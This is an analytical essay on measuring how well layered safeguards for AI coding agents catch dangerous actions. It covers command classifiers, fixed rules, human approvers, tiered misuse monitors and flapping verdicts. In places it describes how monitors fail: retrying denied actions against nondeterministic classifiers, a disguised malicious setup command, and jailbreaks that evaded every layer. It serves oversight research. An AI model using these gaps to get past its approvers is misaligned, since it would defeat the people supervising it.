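Consider a test made of *n* pairs of cases, each with one dangerous and one harmless member. Both members of pair *i* show the approver exactly the same input, *x*ᵢ. Let *b*(*x*ᵢ) be the probability that the approver blocks when it receives that input. The expected recall is the average of *b*(*x*ᵢ) over the dangerous members:

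expected recall = (*b*(*x*₁) + … + *b*(*x*ₙ)) / *n*

The expected false-block rate is the average over the harmless members. Their inputs are the same, so the sum is the same, and

expected recall = expected false-block rate

This holds for any model, any prompt and any threshold. Making the approver stricter raises both rates equally. If users will tolerate false blocks in only 1% of such cases, the approver can stop only 1% of the dangerous ones. The problem doesn't show up in coverage, which is 100% because every dangerous case reaches the approver.

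Wu and colleagues built 102 pairs of this kind from 13 small projects. In each pair, the user asks the agent to run a tool that comes with the project. The harmless version does only what the user asked, while the dangerous version also deletes or overwrites a file that the request didn't mention. The files, request and command are otherwise identical.

The labels are more reliable than those in most agent tests. The researchers ran every tool to confirm that the dangerous versions caused damage and the harmless ones did not. A program then determined the outcome of each test from the files that remained. The researchers compared several approvers, including CARE, which applies fixed rules and refers unclear commands to a model, and TS-Guard, a guard model for tool calls.

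| Approver | Harmful command blocked | Harmless counterpart blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode with a substitute classifier model | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Caper | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The first five approvers decide from text, and their two rates are equal or differ by one case. The percentages in the middle column are out of all 102 dangerous tasks, including any in which the agent never ran the harmful command, so they are not quite recall.

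Caper, the system Wu and colleagues propose, avoids the equality by giving the approver different information. It runs each command in a sandbox with no network access, records what happens and sends a short report to an approver model. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. When a tool deletes a source file, the deletion appears in the report for the dangerous case but not in the report for its harmless counterpart.

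Without these reports, the same approver model was much stricter than the other text-based approvers. Damage occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran with no approver, but the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless counterparts. With the reports, damage fell to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked only one of the 102 harmless counterparts.

A possibly simpler solution is for the classifier to read the project's scripts before deciding, as Cursor's can. In a similar approach, Wu and colleagues had a model read the files behind each command and predict its effects. Damage fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless counterparts. Some of the tools were compiled programs that the model couldn't read, and the approver blocked every harmless one. A better model might do well on readable scripts, but compiled programs would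 remain a problem.

#### How far these results go

Wu and colleagues tested their own system on pairs they designed to expose the weakness it addresses, and they ran each task once. They ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so the 3.9% does not measure Anthropic's product as users get it. The derivation applies to any classifier model that receives identical inputs, but the exact block rate may differ.

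Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, a broader set of coding tasks that other researchers created. Within Claude Code, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. These figures use SABER's scoring as revised by Wu and colleagues to remove false positives. The original scoring gives a similar drop, from 16.0% to 12.2%.

Caper could miss a program that behaves harmlessly in the sandbox and does damage later, and neither set of tasks includes an attacker who tries this. Better information also improves a layer's recall only on the cases it examines, and Caper examines only shell commands, leaving file edits to the coding agent's other checks. It would therefore not have examined the 51 unsafe edits that bypassed auto mode's classifier in the test by Ji and colleagues.

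Coverage on the paired tasks would also vary widely between products. Wu and colleagues did not test Codex because most of the harms in their tasks happen inside the workspace and would not reach Codex's reviewer by default. Even an excellent reviewer would therefore have low end-to-end recall on those tasks.

### The precedent in legal document review

Lawyers faced the same measurement problem well before coding agents existed. Parties to a lawsuit often have to find the relevant documents among millions of emails and other files and hand them over. To reduce the work, they may first discard every document that doesn't match a list of keywords. Software then selects the documents most likely to be relevant (technology-assisted review), and people check the selection. The other side receives a relevant document only if it passes all three steps.

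Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, calculate how successive steps reduce recall. If each of three steps retains 85% of the relevant documents it receives, end-to-end recall is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61%. Removing the keyword filter, one of the three steps, raises it to 72%. Grossman and Cormack have a commercial interest in machine review because they hold trademarks and a patent on methods for it, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

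A year later, Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, accused vendors of reporting recall for the software alone and ignoring the relevant documents that keywords or human reviewers had excluded. In their example, the three steps have recalls of 70%, 80% and 75%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the software's 80%, although the whole process finds only 42% of the relevant documents.

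Litigation over Biomet's hip implants shows how easily recall for one step can be confused with recall for the whole process. According to the Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), Biomet used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million before applying the review software. This kept 20% of the documents and, according to an estimate cited by Grossman and Cormack, about 60% of the relevant ones. The court concluded that the process had missed a "comparatively modest number of documents". Grossman and Cormack object that the 60% covered only the keyword step, so recall for the whole process must have been substantially lower. For example, if the later steps had kept 80% of the relevant documents that reached them, end-to-end recall would have been 48%.

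The court still accepted Biomet's approach. It asked whether the search was reasonable, not whether a better one existed, and noted that testing the plaintiffs' proposal could cost millions of dollars. The Sedona Conference reports that courts disagree about keyword filtering before machine review, though recent decisions increasingly permit it. In *Rio Tinto*, the judge wrote that such filtering should not occur "in a perfect world" but allowed it because the parties had agreed.

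Exempting routine edits from a safety classifier can be reasonable for similar reasons. Reviewing everything takes time and money, and a developer may decide the extra protection isn't worth it. End-to-end recall should still include the cases left unexamined, even when there is a good reason for exempting them.

#### Sampling what the filter removed

People who design a filter tend to overestimate how much it finds. In a 1985 experiment that Grossman and Cormack describe, lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, and nothing in the results showed them how many they had missed.

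Grossman and Cormack recommend checking random samples from four groups of documents: those that reviewers marked relevant, those that reviewers marked irrelevant, those that the software excluded, and those that the keywords excluded. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for ESI* (2023) likewise has separate appendices for validating exclusions by search terms and for validating the review itself. For a coding agent, the equivalent is to sample actions that the classifier blocked, actions that it allowed, and actions that never reached it. The developer can then scale the sampled counts up to the size of each group, as in the cancer screening example, and estimate coverage, layer recall and end-to-end recall from the same labels.

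The number of dangerous cases in a sample matters more than the sample's size. Grossman and Cormack warn that practitioners often cite a margin of error of 5 points for a random sample of 385 documents, although the margin for recall can be several times larger. If 10% of the documents are relevant, the sample contains about 38 relevant ones, and a recall estimate of 70% has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. Dangerous actions are far rarer. If one unexamined action in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 385 has about a 68% chance of containing none, so a clean sample of that size is weak evidence that the exemption is safe.

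The people who label the sample should also not know what the system decided. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, say that recall estimates are valid only when the relevance judgments are independent, which they rarely are in litigation. They propose mixing blinded assessments into the review process. A developer could likewise hide from the labellers both the classifier's verdict and whether an action reached the classifier.

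## Why rules and a classifier should not share one recall figure

A developer could merge the test cases for the fixed rules with the classifier's test set, run the whole system on them, and report the share of dangerous cases it stops as pooled recall. Like end-to-end recall, this figure counts a catch whichever layer made it, and a single number is easy to publish. But it combines two different kinds of evidence, and how much each kind counts depends on the developer's choice of test cases.

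Suppose someone other than the author of the rules collects 400 ways of writing forbidden commands, and the rules block 380 of them, or 95%. They would block the same 380 on a second run, so the 95% has no margin of error for that version of the code and that list of commands.

Suppose also that the classifier blocks 70 of 100 dangerous cases that need judgement. Those cases are only a sample of the ambiguous situations that will come up in use, so the 70% is an estimate, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 60% to 78%. The classifier's misses are also harder to fix than a rule's, because rewording its prompt to correct one verdict can change others. Anthropic tried to reword its classifier's prompt to stop it mistaking vague requests for consent, and found no version that helped more than it hurt.

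Together, the two layers stop 450 of 500 cases, a pooled recall of 90%. The same formula gives an interval of 87% to 92%, which makes the classifier's recall look much more certain than it is.

### The mix of cases

If *w* is the share of test cases that belong to the rules, then

pooled recall = *w* × rule recall + (1 − *w*) × classifier recall

With the rules at 95% and the classifier at 70%, the result depends on *w*:

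| Pattern cases | Judgement cases | Pooled recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 82.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 75% |

Neither layer changed between these rows. A developer can end up in the top row without being dishonest, because a script can produce hundreds of pattern cases, such as different spellings of a force-push, in a minute, while real overeager actions are scarce. Adding 500 more pattern cases to the 500 above, with the rules still at 95%, would raise pooled recall to 92.5%.

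Pooled recall can also stay the same while the protection changes. Say the next release fixes all 20 pattern misses, but a new underlying model lowers the classifier's recall from 70% to 50%. The system now stops 400 pattern cases and 50 judgement cases, which is again 450 of 500, so the published figure is still 90%. But users who depend on the classifier to catch a misread request are considerably worse off.

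Pooled recall can even make the worse of two products look better. A competitor whose rules catch 98% and whose classifier catches 80% is better on both measures, but on a test set with 20% pattern cases its pooled recall is 83.6%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

In coding agents, users write some of the rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands. A pooled recall figure describes the rules the developer tested, which may differ from the rules a given user has.

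### When either layer may block

The arithmetic so far assigns each case to one layer, but in practice the layers overlap. A deny rule might match a force-push that the classifier would also have blocked, and the protection two layers give depends on how often this happens.

Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the recalls of two layers on the same dangerous cases, and let *b* be the share of those cases that both would block. If a block from either layer is enough to stop an action, then

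recall = *r*₁ + *r*₂ − *b*

The subtraction avoids counting the shared catches twice. If an action stops only when both layers agree, recall is simply *b*.

The individual recalls do not determine *b*. They only limit it: *b* can't exceed the smaller of the two, and it can't be less than *r*₁ + *r*₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). For layers with recalls of 80% and 70%, the possibilities are:

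| Overlap between the layers | Both would block (*b*) | Recall if either may block | Recall if both must agree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smallest possible | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Independent | 56% | 94% | 56% |
| Largest possible | 70% | 80% | 70% |

Multiplying the layers' miss rates, as people often do, gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 here, or a combined recall of 94%. This is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that the second layer is as good at catching the cases the first one missed as it is at catching the others. A well-disguised dangerous case is likely to be hard for every layer, so the true figure will usually be lower.

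Willison describes an attack that might defeat several layers at once. The instructions for a third-party software package include downloading some model files with a named tool before running the tests. The tool is malicious and sends out whatever data it can find. The command looks like ordinary setup, so nobody would have a reason to write a deny rule for it, and a busy developer would probably approve it. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it.

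Designers can try to reduce such overlap by giving the layers different information. In Claude Code, a separate detector scans web pages, files and other tool output for hostile instructions, while the classifier evaluates the agent's actions without receiving that output. Anthropic argues that the two layers compound because an attacker has to evade the detector and then get the agent to propose an action the classifier will allow. This is plausible because text crafted to fool the classifier never reaches it directly. But Anthropic's account of the design doesn't include figures for how often both layers fail on the same attack, and without them we can't tell how much the second layer adds.

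Letting either layer block an action can also increase false alarms. If one layer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and the other wrongly blocks 2%, together they will block between 2% and 3%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

### When both layers must agree

Auto mode's two-stage classifier works the other way round, because it blocks an action only if both stages object. Its recall is therefore

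recall = first-stage recall × share of correct flags that the second stage keeps

The stage-by-stage miss rates on the 52 real overeager actions, 6.6% for the first stage and 17% for both, are enough to work out the missing term:

(1 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.066) = 0.83 / 0.934 ≈ 0.89

So the second stage keeps about 89% of the first stage's correct blocks and releases the rest. (The match with auto mode's 89% in the study of human testers is a coincidence.) On the synthetic exfiltration attempts, it keeps 0.943/0.982, or 96%. It keeps only 0.4/8.5, or about 5%, of the false blocks on ordinary traffic. Many developers would accept losing about a tenth of the correct blocks to remove about 95% of the false ones.

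The 89% is based on only 52 actions, of which the second stage released about five, so an uncertainty interval for the share it keeps would run from roughly 77% to 95%. The 89% also doesn't measure how the second stage would perform by itself, because that stage never evaluates the dangerous actions that the first stage allows.

If an allow rule lets matching commands skip the classifier, the system blocks a command only when the rule doesn't match it and the classifier flags it. Adding an allow rule can therefore lower recall but never raise it, and the reverse is true of a deny rule. A single recall figure for "rules and classifier" combines both kinds of rule.

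### People and the classifier on the same commands

Finding out whether two layers miss the same things requires recording both verdicts on the same cases. Anthropic's August 2026 study did this with people, rather than fixed rules, as one of the layers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also had the classifier judge the same commands.

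Anthropic published both totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a block from either side had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. If their misses were independent, the expected figure would be 1 − (116/1,053) × (910/1,053), or 90.5%.

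The gap is only 0.9 points because people could add very little in the first place. They blocked 13.6% of all the commands, so if their misses were independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that it allowed. They caught six, or 5.2%, so they were less than half as good at catching the classifier's misses as their overall recall suggests.

If each tester's command is an independent case, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the study used. If many testers got the same few commands, a single command that both sides missed could account for much of the overlap. That would still be a shared weakness, but there would be less evidence that it extends to other commands.

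Fatigue lowers testers' recall, but it doesn't explain why their misses overlap with the classifier's. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. A tired tester misses more commands of every kind, including those the classifier catches.

The study's testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which could have made them careless. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Data from actual use suggest that the setting does not fully explain their inattention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so people evidently do push back when a request seems worth reading.

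The dangerous commands were also more blatant than most overeager actions, and each tester faced only one. The comparison covers only misses. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for either side on matched harmless commands, so we can't tell how many unnecessary interruptions came with the 89%.

The combined 89.6% is hypothetical too, because no tester worked alongside the classifier. If a person and the classifier both reviewed every command in a product, the person might pay even less attention, expecting the classifier to catch anything serious.

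### Which layer gets the credit

The same table shows why counting catches per layer can mislead. Many systems stop at the first layer that blocks, so their logs credit that layer and never record what the next one would have done. The credit then depends on the order:

| Order of review | Credited to people | Credited to the classifier | Total stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People first | 143 | 800 | 943 |
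| Classifier first | 6 | 937 | 943 |

People catch 143 commands on their own, but they add six catches to a system that already has the classifier. Both counts are correct, and both come from the same verdicts on the same commands.

The second quantity is the layer's marginal contribution:

marginal contribution = recall with every layer on − recall with this layer off

Catches made by only one layer account for 0.6 points for people and 76.0 points for the classifier. The remaining 13.0 points of the combined 89.6% come from 137 catches that both layers made, and which either layer would still make if the other were switched off. Anyone who splits the full 89.6% between the two layers has to choose how to divide this overlap, and readers need to know how it was divided.

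An evaluator can measure the overlap between fixed rules and a classifier by running the classifier on commands that a deny rule already blocks and recording its verdicts without acting on them. The classifier may catch everything a rule matches, in which case the rule adds no coverage. The rule can still be worth keeping because its verdict on a given command will stay the same.

Replaying single commands leaves out what the agent does next. After a block, Claude Code instructs the agent to look for a safer route, and the agent may find one, give up or try something else dangerous. Switching off a layer for whole sessions captures these later actions. Wu and colleagues did this by running their agent with no approver.

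Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, also ran whole attacks with the approval layers on and off. It made ten attempts at each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models. With permission checks off, an average of 0.09% succeeded, which would be about two of the 2,160 attempts across the three models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded under Auto-review and 19.03% in Full Access mode.

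The test doesn't show which approval layer is stronger, because auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack unaided, so auto mode lowered the attack success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Codex's protections lowered it by 13.2 points, stopping about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A reader who compared only the success rates with protection on, 0% for auto mode and 5.83% for Codex, would miss this difference and probably conclude that auto mode is the stronger safeguard.

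The comparison also isn't neutral between the models, because Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an earlier Claude model and OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review by the time Anthropic published. Full Access mode presumably also disables Codex's sandbox, in which case some of the 13.2 points come from the sandbox rather than the reviewer.

Comparing users who have a layer on with users who have it off is a weaker method. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and habits. Both rates also cover only flagged sessions, so their ratio may not hold for ordinary use.

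### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, gives separate figures for successive layers of a system that guards against help with biological weapons. A fast topical classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning monitor determines whether the content is dangerous enough to withhold. The monitor can block only what the classifier passes on, so content is blocked only if both flag it.

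| Tier | What it has to recognise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Topical classifier | Biology, among all conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous content, among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The two recalls come from different tasks, so they can't be combined into one figure for the pair. Multiplying them gives 80.4%, which falls within the 79.8% to 83.8% range that the overlap formula allows for two layers that must agree, but both calculations require recalls on the same dangerous cases. The 96.0% is the topical classifier's recall on biology conversations in general, most of which are presumably harmless. Its recall could be higher on openly dangerous requests and lower on disguised ones.

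OpenAI also made the reasoning monitor's test deliberately hard by including borderline cases and jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The 83.8% helps track progress on difficult cases, but it doesn't estimate recall in ordinary use. OpenAI took both rows from tests for an earlier product that used the same monitoring models.

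The model's own training to refuse adds another layer. GPT-5's main reasoning model, without help from the monitor, answered safely on 92.1% of a set of challenging prompts from biology experts. If the monitor's misses were independent of the model's, 1.3% of such prompts would get past both (the model's 7.9% miss rate times the monitor's 16.2%). If the monitor missed everything the model missed, the figure would be 7.9%. The separate test results can't narrow this range.

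OpenAI's card contains some direct evidence from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants made 28,367 attempts to extract help with biological weapons and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks, which OpenAI sorted into six types. It reviewed ten examples of each type and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and that the other two were grading errors. The second layer's recall on cases that got past the first is the figure a reader needs, and here it is much higher than 83.8%.

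But it may not hold up against a determined attacker. Someone who has to beat two layers will keep searching until a prompt beats both, then reuse that prompt. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with inside information about the monitor, found several jailbreaks that defeated the model but that the monitor flagged, and one that evaded every layer. OpenAI was patching that last jailbreak at the time of publication.

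A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported the opposite kind of figure. It gives recall for the tiered monitor as a whole, in biology and in cybersecurity, but none for the individual tiers. It does break the results down by whether the monitor judged the user's prompt or the model's response. The last column below is a calculation, not a figure from OpenAI:

| | Prompt | Response | Overall | Overall if independent |
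|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but it probably counts a conversation as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the response. The figures are consistent with that, since each overall recall is higher than both of its parts. If all three columns also cover the same conversations, the two checks miss many of the same ones. In biology, the prompt check catches 87.7% of all cases but only about half of those the response check misses. In cybersecurity, the response check misses 20.2% of cases, and the prompt check catches only 4% of those, or 0.8 percentage points.

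That much overlap is not surprising when the same monitoring system checks both texts. A second check by the same system adds less than a check by a different one, and in cybersecurity it appears to add almost nothing. OpenAI trained the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. But the card doesn't report how often the model and the monitor fail on the same prompts, so readers can't tell whether this worked.

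The 94.8% and 80.6% also depend on the mix of cases in OpenAI's test set, which combines borderline production traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. OpenAI doesn't state the proportions.

The cards in between give less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the same two-tier design for cybersecurity but gives no recall for either tier. It clearly states that its forecasts of harmful output cover only the model, and that the other safeguards should lower the rates in actual use. OpenAI reports that the reasoning classifier for GPT-5.5 identified the high-priority biology jailbreaks that experts had got past the model, but it gives no rate. The GPT-5.6 card describes its reasoning monitor as comparable to GPT-5.5's. So recall is available for the tiers in 2025 and for the whole monitor in 2026, but not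 for both in the same system.

### Why not just report one number?

Users deal with the rules and the classifier as one system. Someone whose remote branches were deleted doesn't care whether a rule or the classifier let the command through, and a company choosing between two coding agents would like one number for each. If an evaluation reports only separate figures, these people have to work out the combined figure themselves, and as the two-tier monitor shows, the separate figures are often not enough to do that.

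This is a good argument for publishing an end-to-end figure, but not for pooling recall across whatever test cases the developer happened to have. The two figures match only if the test set contains each kind of dangerous case in its real-world proportion, and developers rarely know those proportions.

A developer can still report a single recall figure if it states the mix of cases and puts the separate figures for the rules and the classifier next to it. In the example at the start of this section, the developer would report 90% overall on a test set with 80% pattern cases, with 95% for the rules and 70% for the classifier. A team that expects half of its own dangerous cases to need judgement can then calculate an overall recall of 82.5%, provided that its cases are about as hard as the developer's. It could not calculate this from the 90% alone, because many combinations of rule recall,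 classifier recall and mix give the same total.

When each case belongs to one layer, pooled recall falls between the two layer recalls, even if nobody knows how the cases divide between the layers. This system therefore stops between 70% and 95% of the cases its layers judge. Multiplying both limits by coverage gives the limits for end-to-end recall.

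## Verdicts that change between runs and versions

In the example with 500 test cases, the classifier blocked 70 of the 100 cases that needed judgement. On a second run it might block 68 or 73, or a different set of 70. The fixed rules would block the same 380 commands every time.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) measured this difference in a scanner for security bugs in code. Fixed rules pick out suspicious places, and a language model then judges which are real bugs. In ten scans of the same version of Pillow, an image-processing library, the rules found the same 30,594 matches each time, while the model reported between 125 and 147 bugs per scan. The ten scans reported 243 different locations in total, but only 56 appeared in every scan.

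The model also gave the same verdict in all ten scans for 93.1% of the 8,115 places it judged. Its verdicts look much steadier by this measure because it dismissed most of those places every time. An agreement rate over all cases, like accuracy, mostly reflects the harmless ones.

### Why the same input can get a different verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same input often produces different verdicts on different runs.

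Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens comes out ahead, so a verdict can depend on how busy the server is.

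Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave an openly available Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the company changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses matched, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. Developers who run their own classifier can make this change, but those who call another company's model usually can't.

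*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results at temperature 0 also varied with the type and number of graphics processors, and that higher numerical precision reduced the variation.

The wording of a classifier's output can change without changing its verdict. A near-tie between tokens can matter at only one point when a classifier answers with a single token, but at hundreds of points when it reasons first. Claude Code's second stage is therefore probably more affected by near-ties than its first.

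The text around a case can also change the verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models at temperature 0 on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages added. On average, the passages changed the verdict on 10.9% of the requests, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a miss. The two versions of a request are different inputs, but a coding session also fills up with unrelated text, so a classifier might block a command early in a session and allow the same command an hour later.

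Finally, the provider may replace the model or edit its prompt without telling anyone.

### How often verdicts flip

Published flip rates may not be comparable because researchers define them differently. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, counts the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, counts the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If a classifier blocks a case in nine of ten runs, its flip rate on that case is 10% by the first definition and 20% by the second.

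Ayyagari tested four models as judges that pick the better of two answers, running each comparison ten times at temperature 0. On one benchmark, the flip rate (how often two runs of the same comparison disagreed) was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of comparisons, and in the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

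Safety classifiers' verdicts change between runs at rates similar to those for picking the better answer. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) presented five permission systems with proposed actions, only some of which a task needed. They ran Claude Code's auto mode three times on identical input, with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions. Any two runs agreed on 95.4% to 95.9% of verdicts. Across all five systems, agreement ranged from 91% to 98%.

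Auto mode's overall score hardly changed across three runs. The share of unneeded actions it allowed, weighted by potential harm, was 30.1%, 30.9% and 30.3%. But about 145 of the 3,150 verdicts differed between the first run and a repeat, which a developer who compared only the totals would miss. A correct denial became an approval in 80 cases, and a wrong verdict became correct in the other 65 or so.

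### A block probability for each case

Let *b*ᵢ be the probability that a layer blocks dangerous case *i* on any one run. For a fixed rule, *b*ᵢ is either 0 or 1. For a classifier it can be anything in between. The expected recall over *n* cases is the average of these probabilities:

expected recall = (*b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ) / *n*

The share of cases that the layer can be expected to block in every one of *k* independent runs is

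share blocked every time = (*b*₁ᵏ + … + *b*ₙᵏ) / *n*

Suppose classifier A always blocks the same 80% of cases and never blocks the rest, while classifier B blocks every case with a probability of 80%. Both have an expected recall of 80%, but they behave very differently when a dangerous action comes up more than once:

| Independent tries | A lets at least one through | B lets at least one through |
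|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% of cases | 20% of cases |
| 2 | 20% | 36% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% |

The figures for B are 1 − 0.8ᵏ. If many users each face one dangerous action once, A and B let through the same number of these actions on average. The difference matters when an agent or an attacker can try again.

In auto mode, a coding agent can try again after a denial, and Anthropic stops it only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If an agent tried the same action up to three times, B would let it through in 49% of cases (1 − 0.8³). The real figure is probably lower, because Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block.

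Once an attacker finds a command that A misses, that command will work every time against every user, so A isn't simply the safer of the two. But the developer can find the same weakness with a single test run, and can perhaps close it with a fixed rule.

Real classifiers fall between A and B. Gemini's results in Ayyagari's test look mostly like A, in that most verdicts never change, but a minority change often. A report can show this by giving both the expected recall and the share of cases blocked in every run. In medical AI, *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) similarly reports both the average accuracy of a single run and the share of video clips that the model labelled correctly in all three runs.

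### Cases that flap

Cursor repeats its evaluations to look for "flapping", Gomes and McPeak's term for verdicts that change between runs. They found that if the classifier allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the policy or the prompt was usually underspecified. The team then tightened the classifier until its verdicts were more consistent.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) offers some support for this reading. It used fixed rules and a language model to look for security flaws in skills, the add-on packages that give agents new abilities. In a check of 200 skills, 11 verdicts changed when the researchers reran the model at temperature 0, and 18 changed when they reworded its prompt. Seven skills were in both groups, compared with the one or so expected if the two kinds of change were unrelated (11 × 18 / 200). So some skills seem to be borderline enough that any disturbance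 can change their verdicts.

But an unclear policy can't be the whole explanation. Ayyagari's four judges had flip rates that differed about fortyfold on the same task and the same answers. Verdicts can also change where the policy is clear. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), one judge reversed a unanimous verdict on a clear case after the researchers moved an exception unrelated to the case to the front of the policy.

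Stopping a classifier's verdicts from flapping between runs doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. If it allows a dangerous case in all ten runs, its verdict is stable but wrong. A developer who tightens a prompt still has to check each previously unstable case against its label to see whether it settled on the correct verdict.

The same applies to taking a majority vote over several runs. A vote pushes a block probability of 60% towards 100%, but it pushes one of 40% towards zero. It also takes many runs. In Yagubyan's tests of two older OpenAI models, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 runs, and few users would wait for that many reviews of every shell command.

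Lowering the temperature has a similar effect to a vote. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering it just to reduce noise in test results, because this changes the behaviour of the model being tested. If users get the classifier at temperature 1, recall measured at temperature 0 describes a different classifier.

### What repeated runs add to an estimate

Repeating a test is much cheaper than finding new dangerous cases, so it is tempting to run 100 cases five times and report 500 results. The trouble is that the results for one case are related. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, which for recall gives

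variance of estimated recall = (variance between cases + average variance within a case / *k*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of cases and *k* is the number of runs per case. More runs shrink only the second term, while more cases shrink both. Repeating a case adds no information for classifier A, because it has no variance within cases. A repeat is as informative as a new case for classifier B, which has no variance between cases.

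For a classifier in between, suppose five runs of 100 dangerous cases give these results:

| Runs in which the classifier blocked the case | Cases |
|---:|---:|
| 5 of 5 | 70 |
| 3 of 5 | 10 |
| 2 of 5 | 10 |
| 0 of 5 | 10 |

The classifier made 400 blocks in 500 tries, so its estimated recall is 80%, and it blocked 70% of the cases every time. Treating the 500 tries as independent would give a 95% margin of error of 3.5 points, which is too narrow. The correct method is to work out the share of runs in which the classifier blocked each case, *s*ᵢ, and then calculate the margin from those 100 shares:

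margin = 1.96 × √(Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)))

Here *s̄* is the average of the shares, 0.8. The sum of squares is 11.2, so the margin is 1.96 × √(11.2/9,900), or 6.6 points. A single run of the same 100 cases would have had a margin of about 7.8 points, so the 400 extra tries narrowed it by little more than a point. Using 400 new cases instead would have narrowed it to about 3.5 points.

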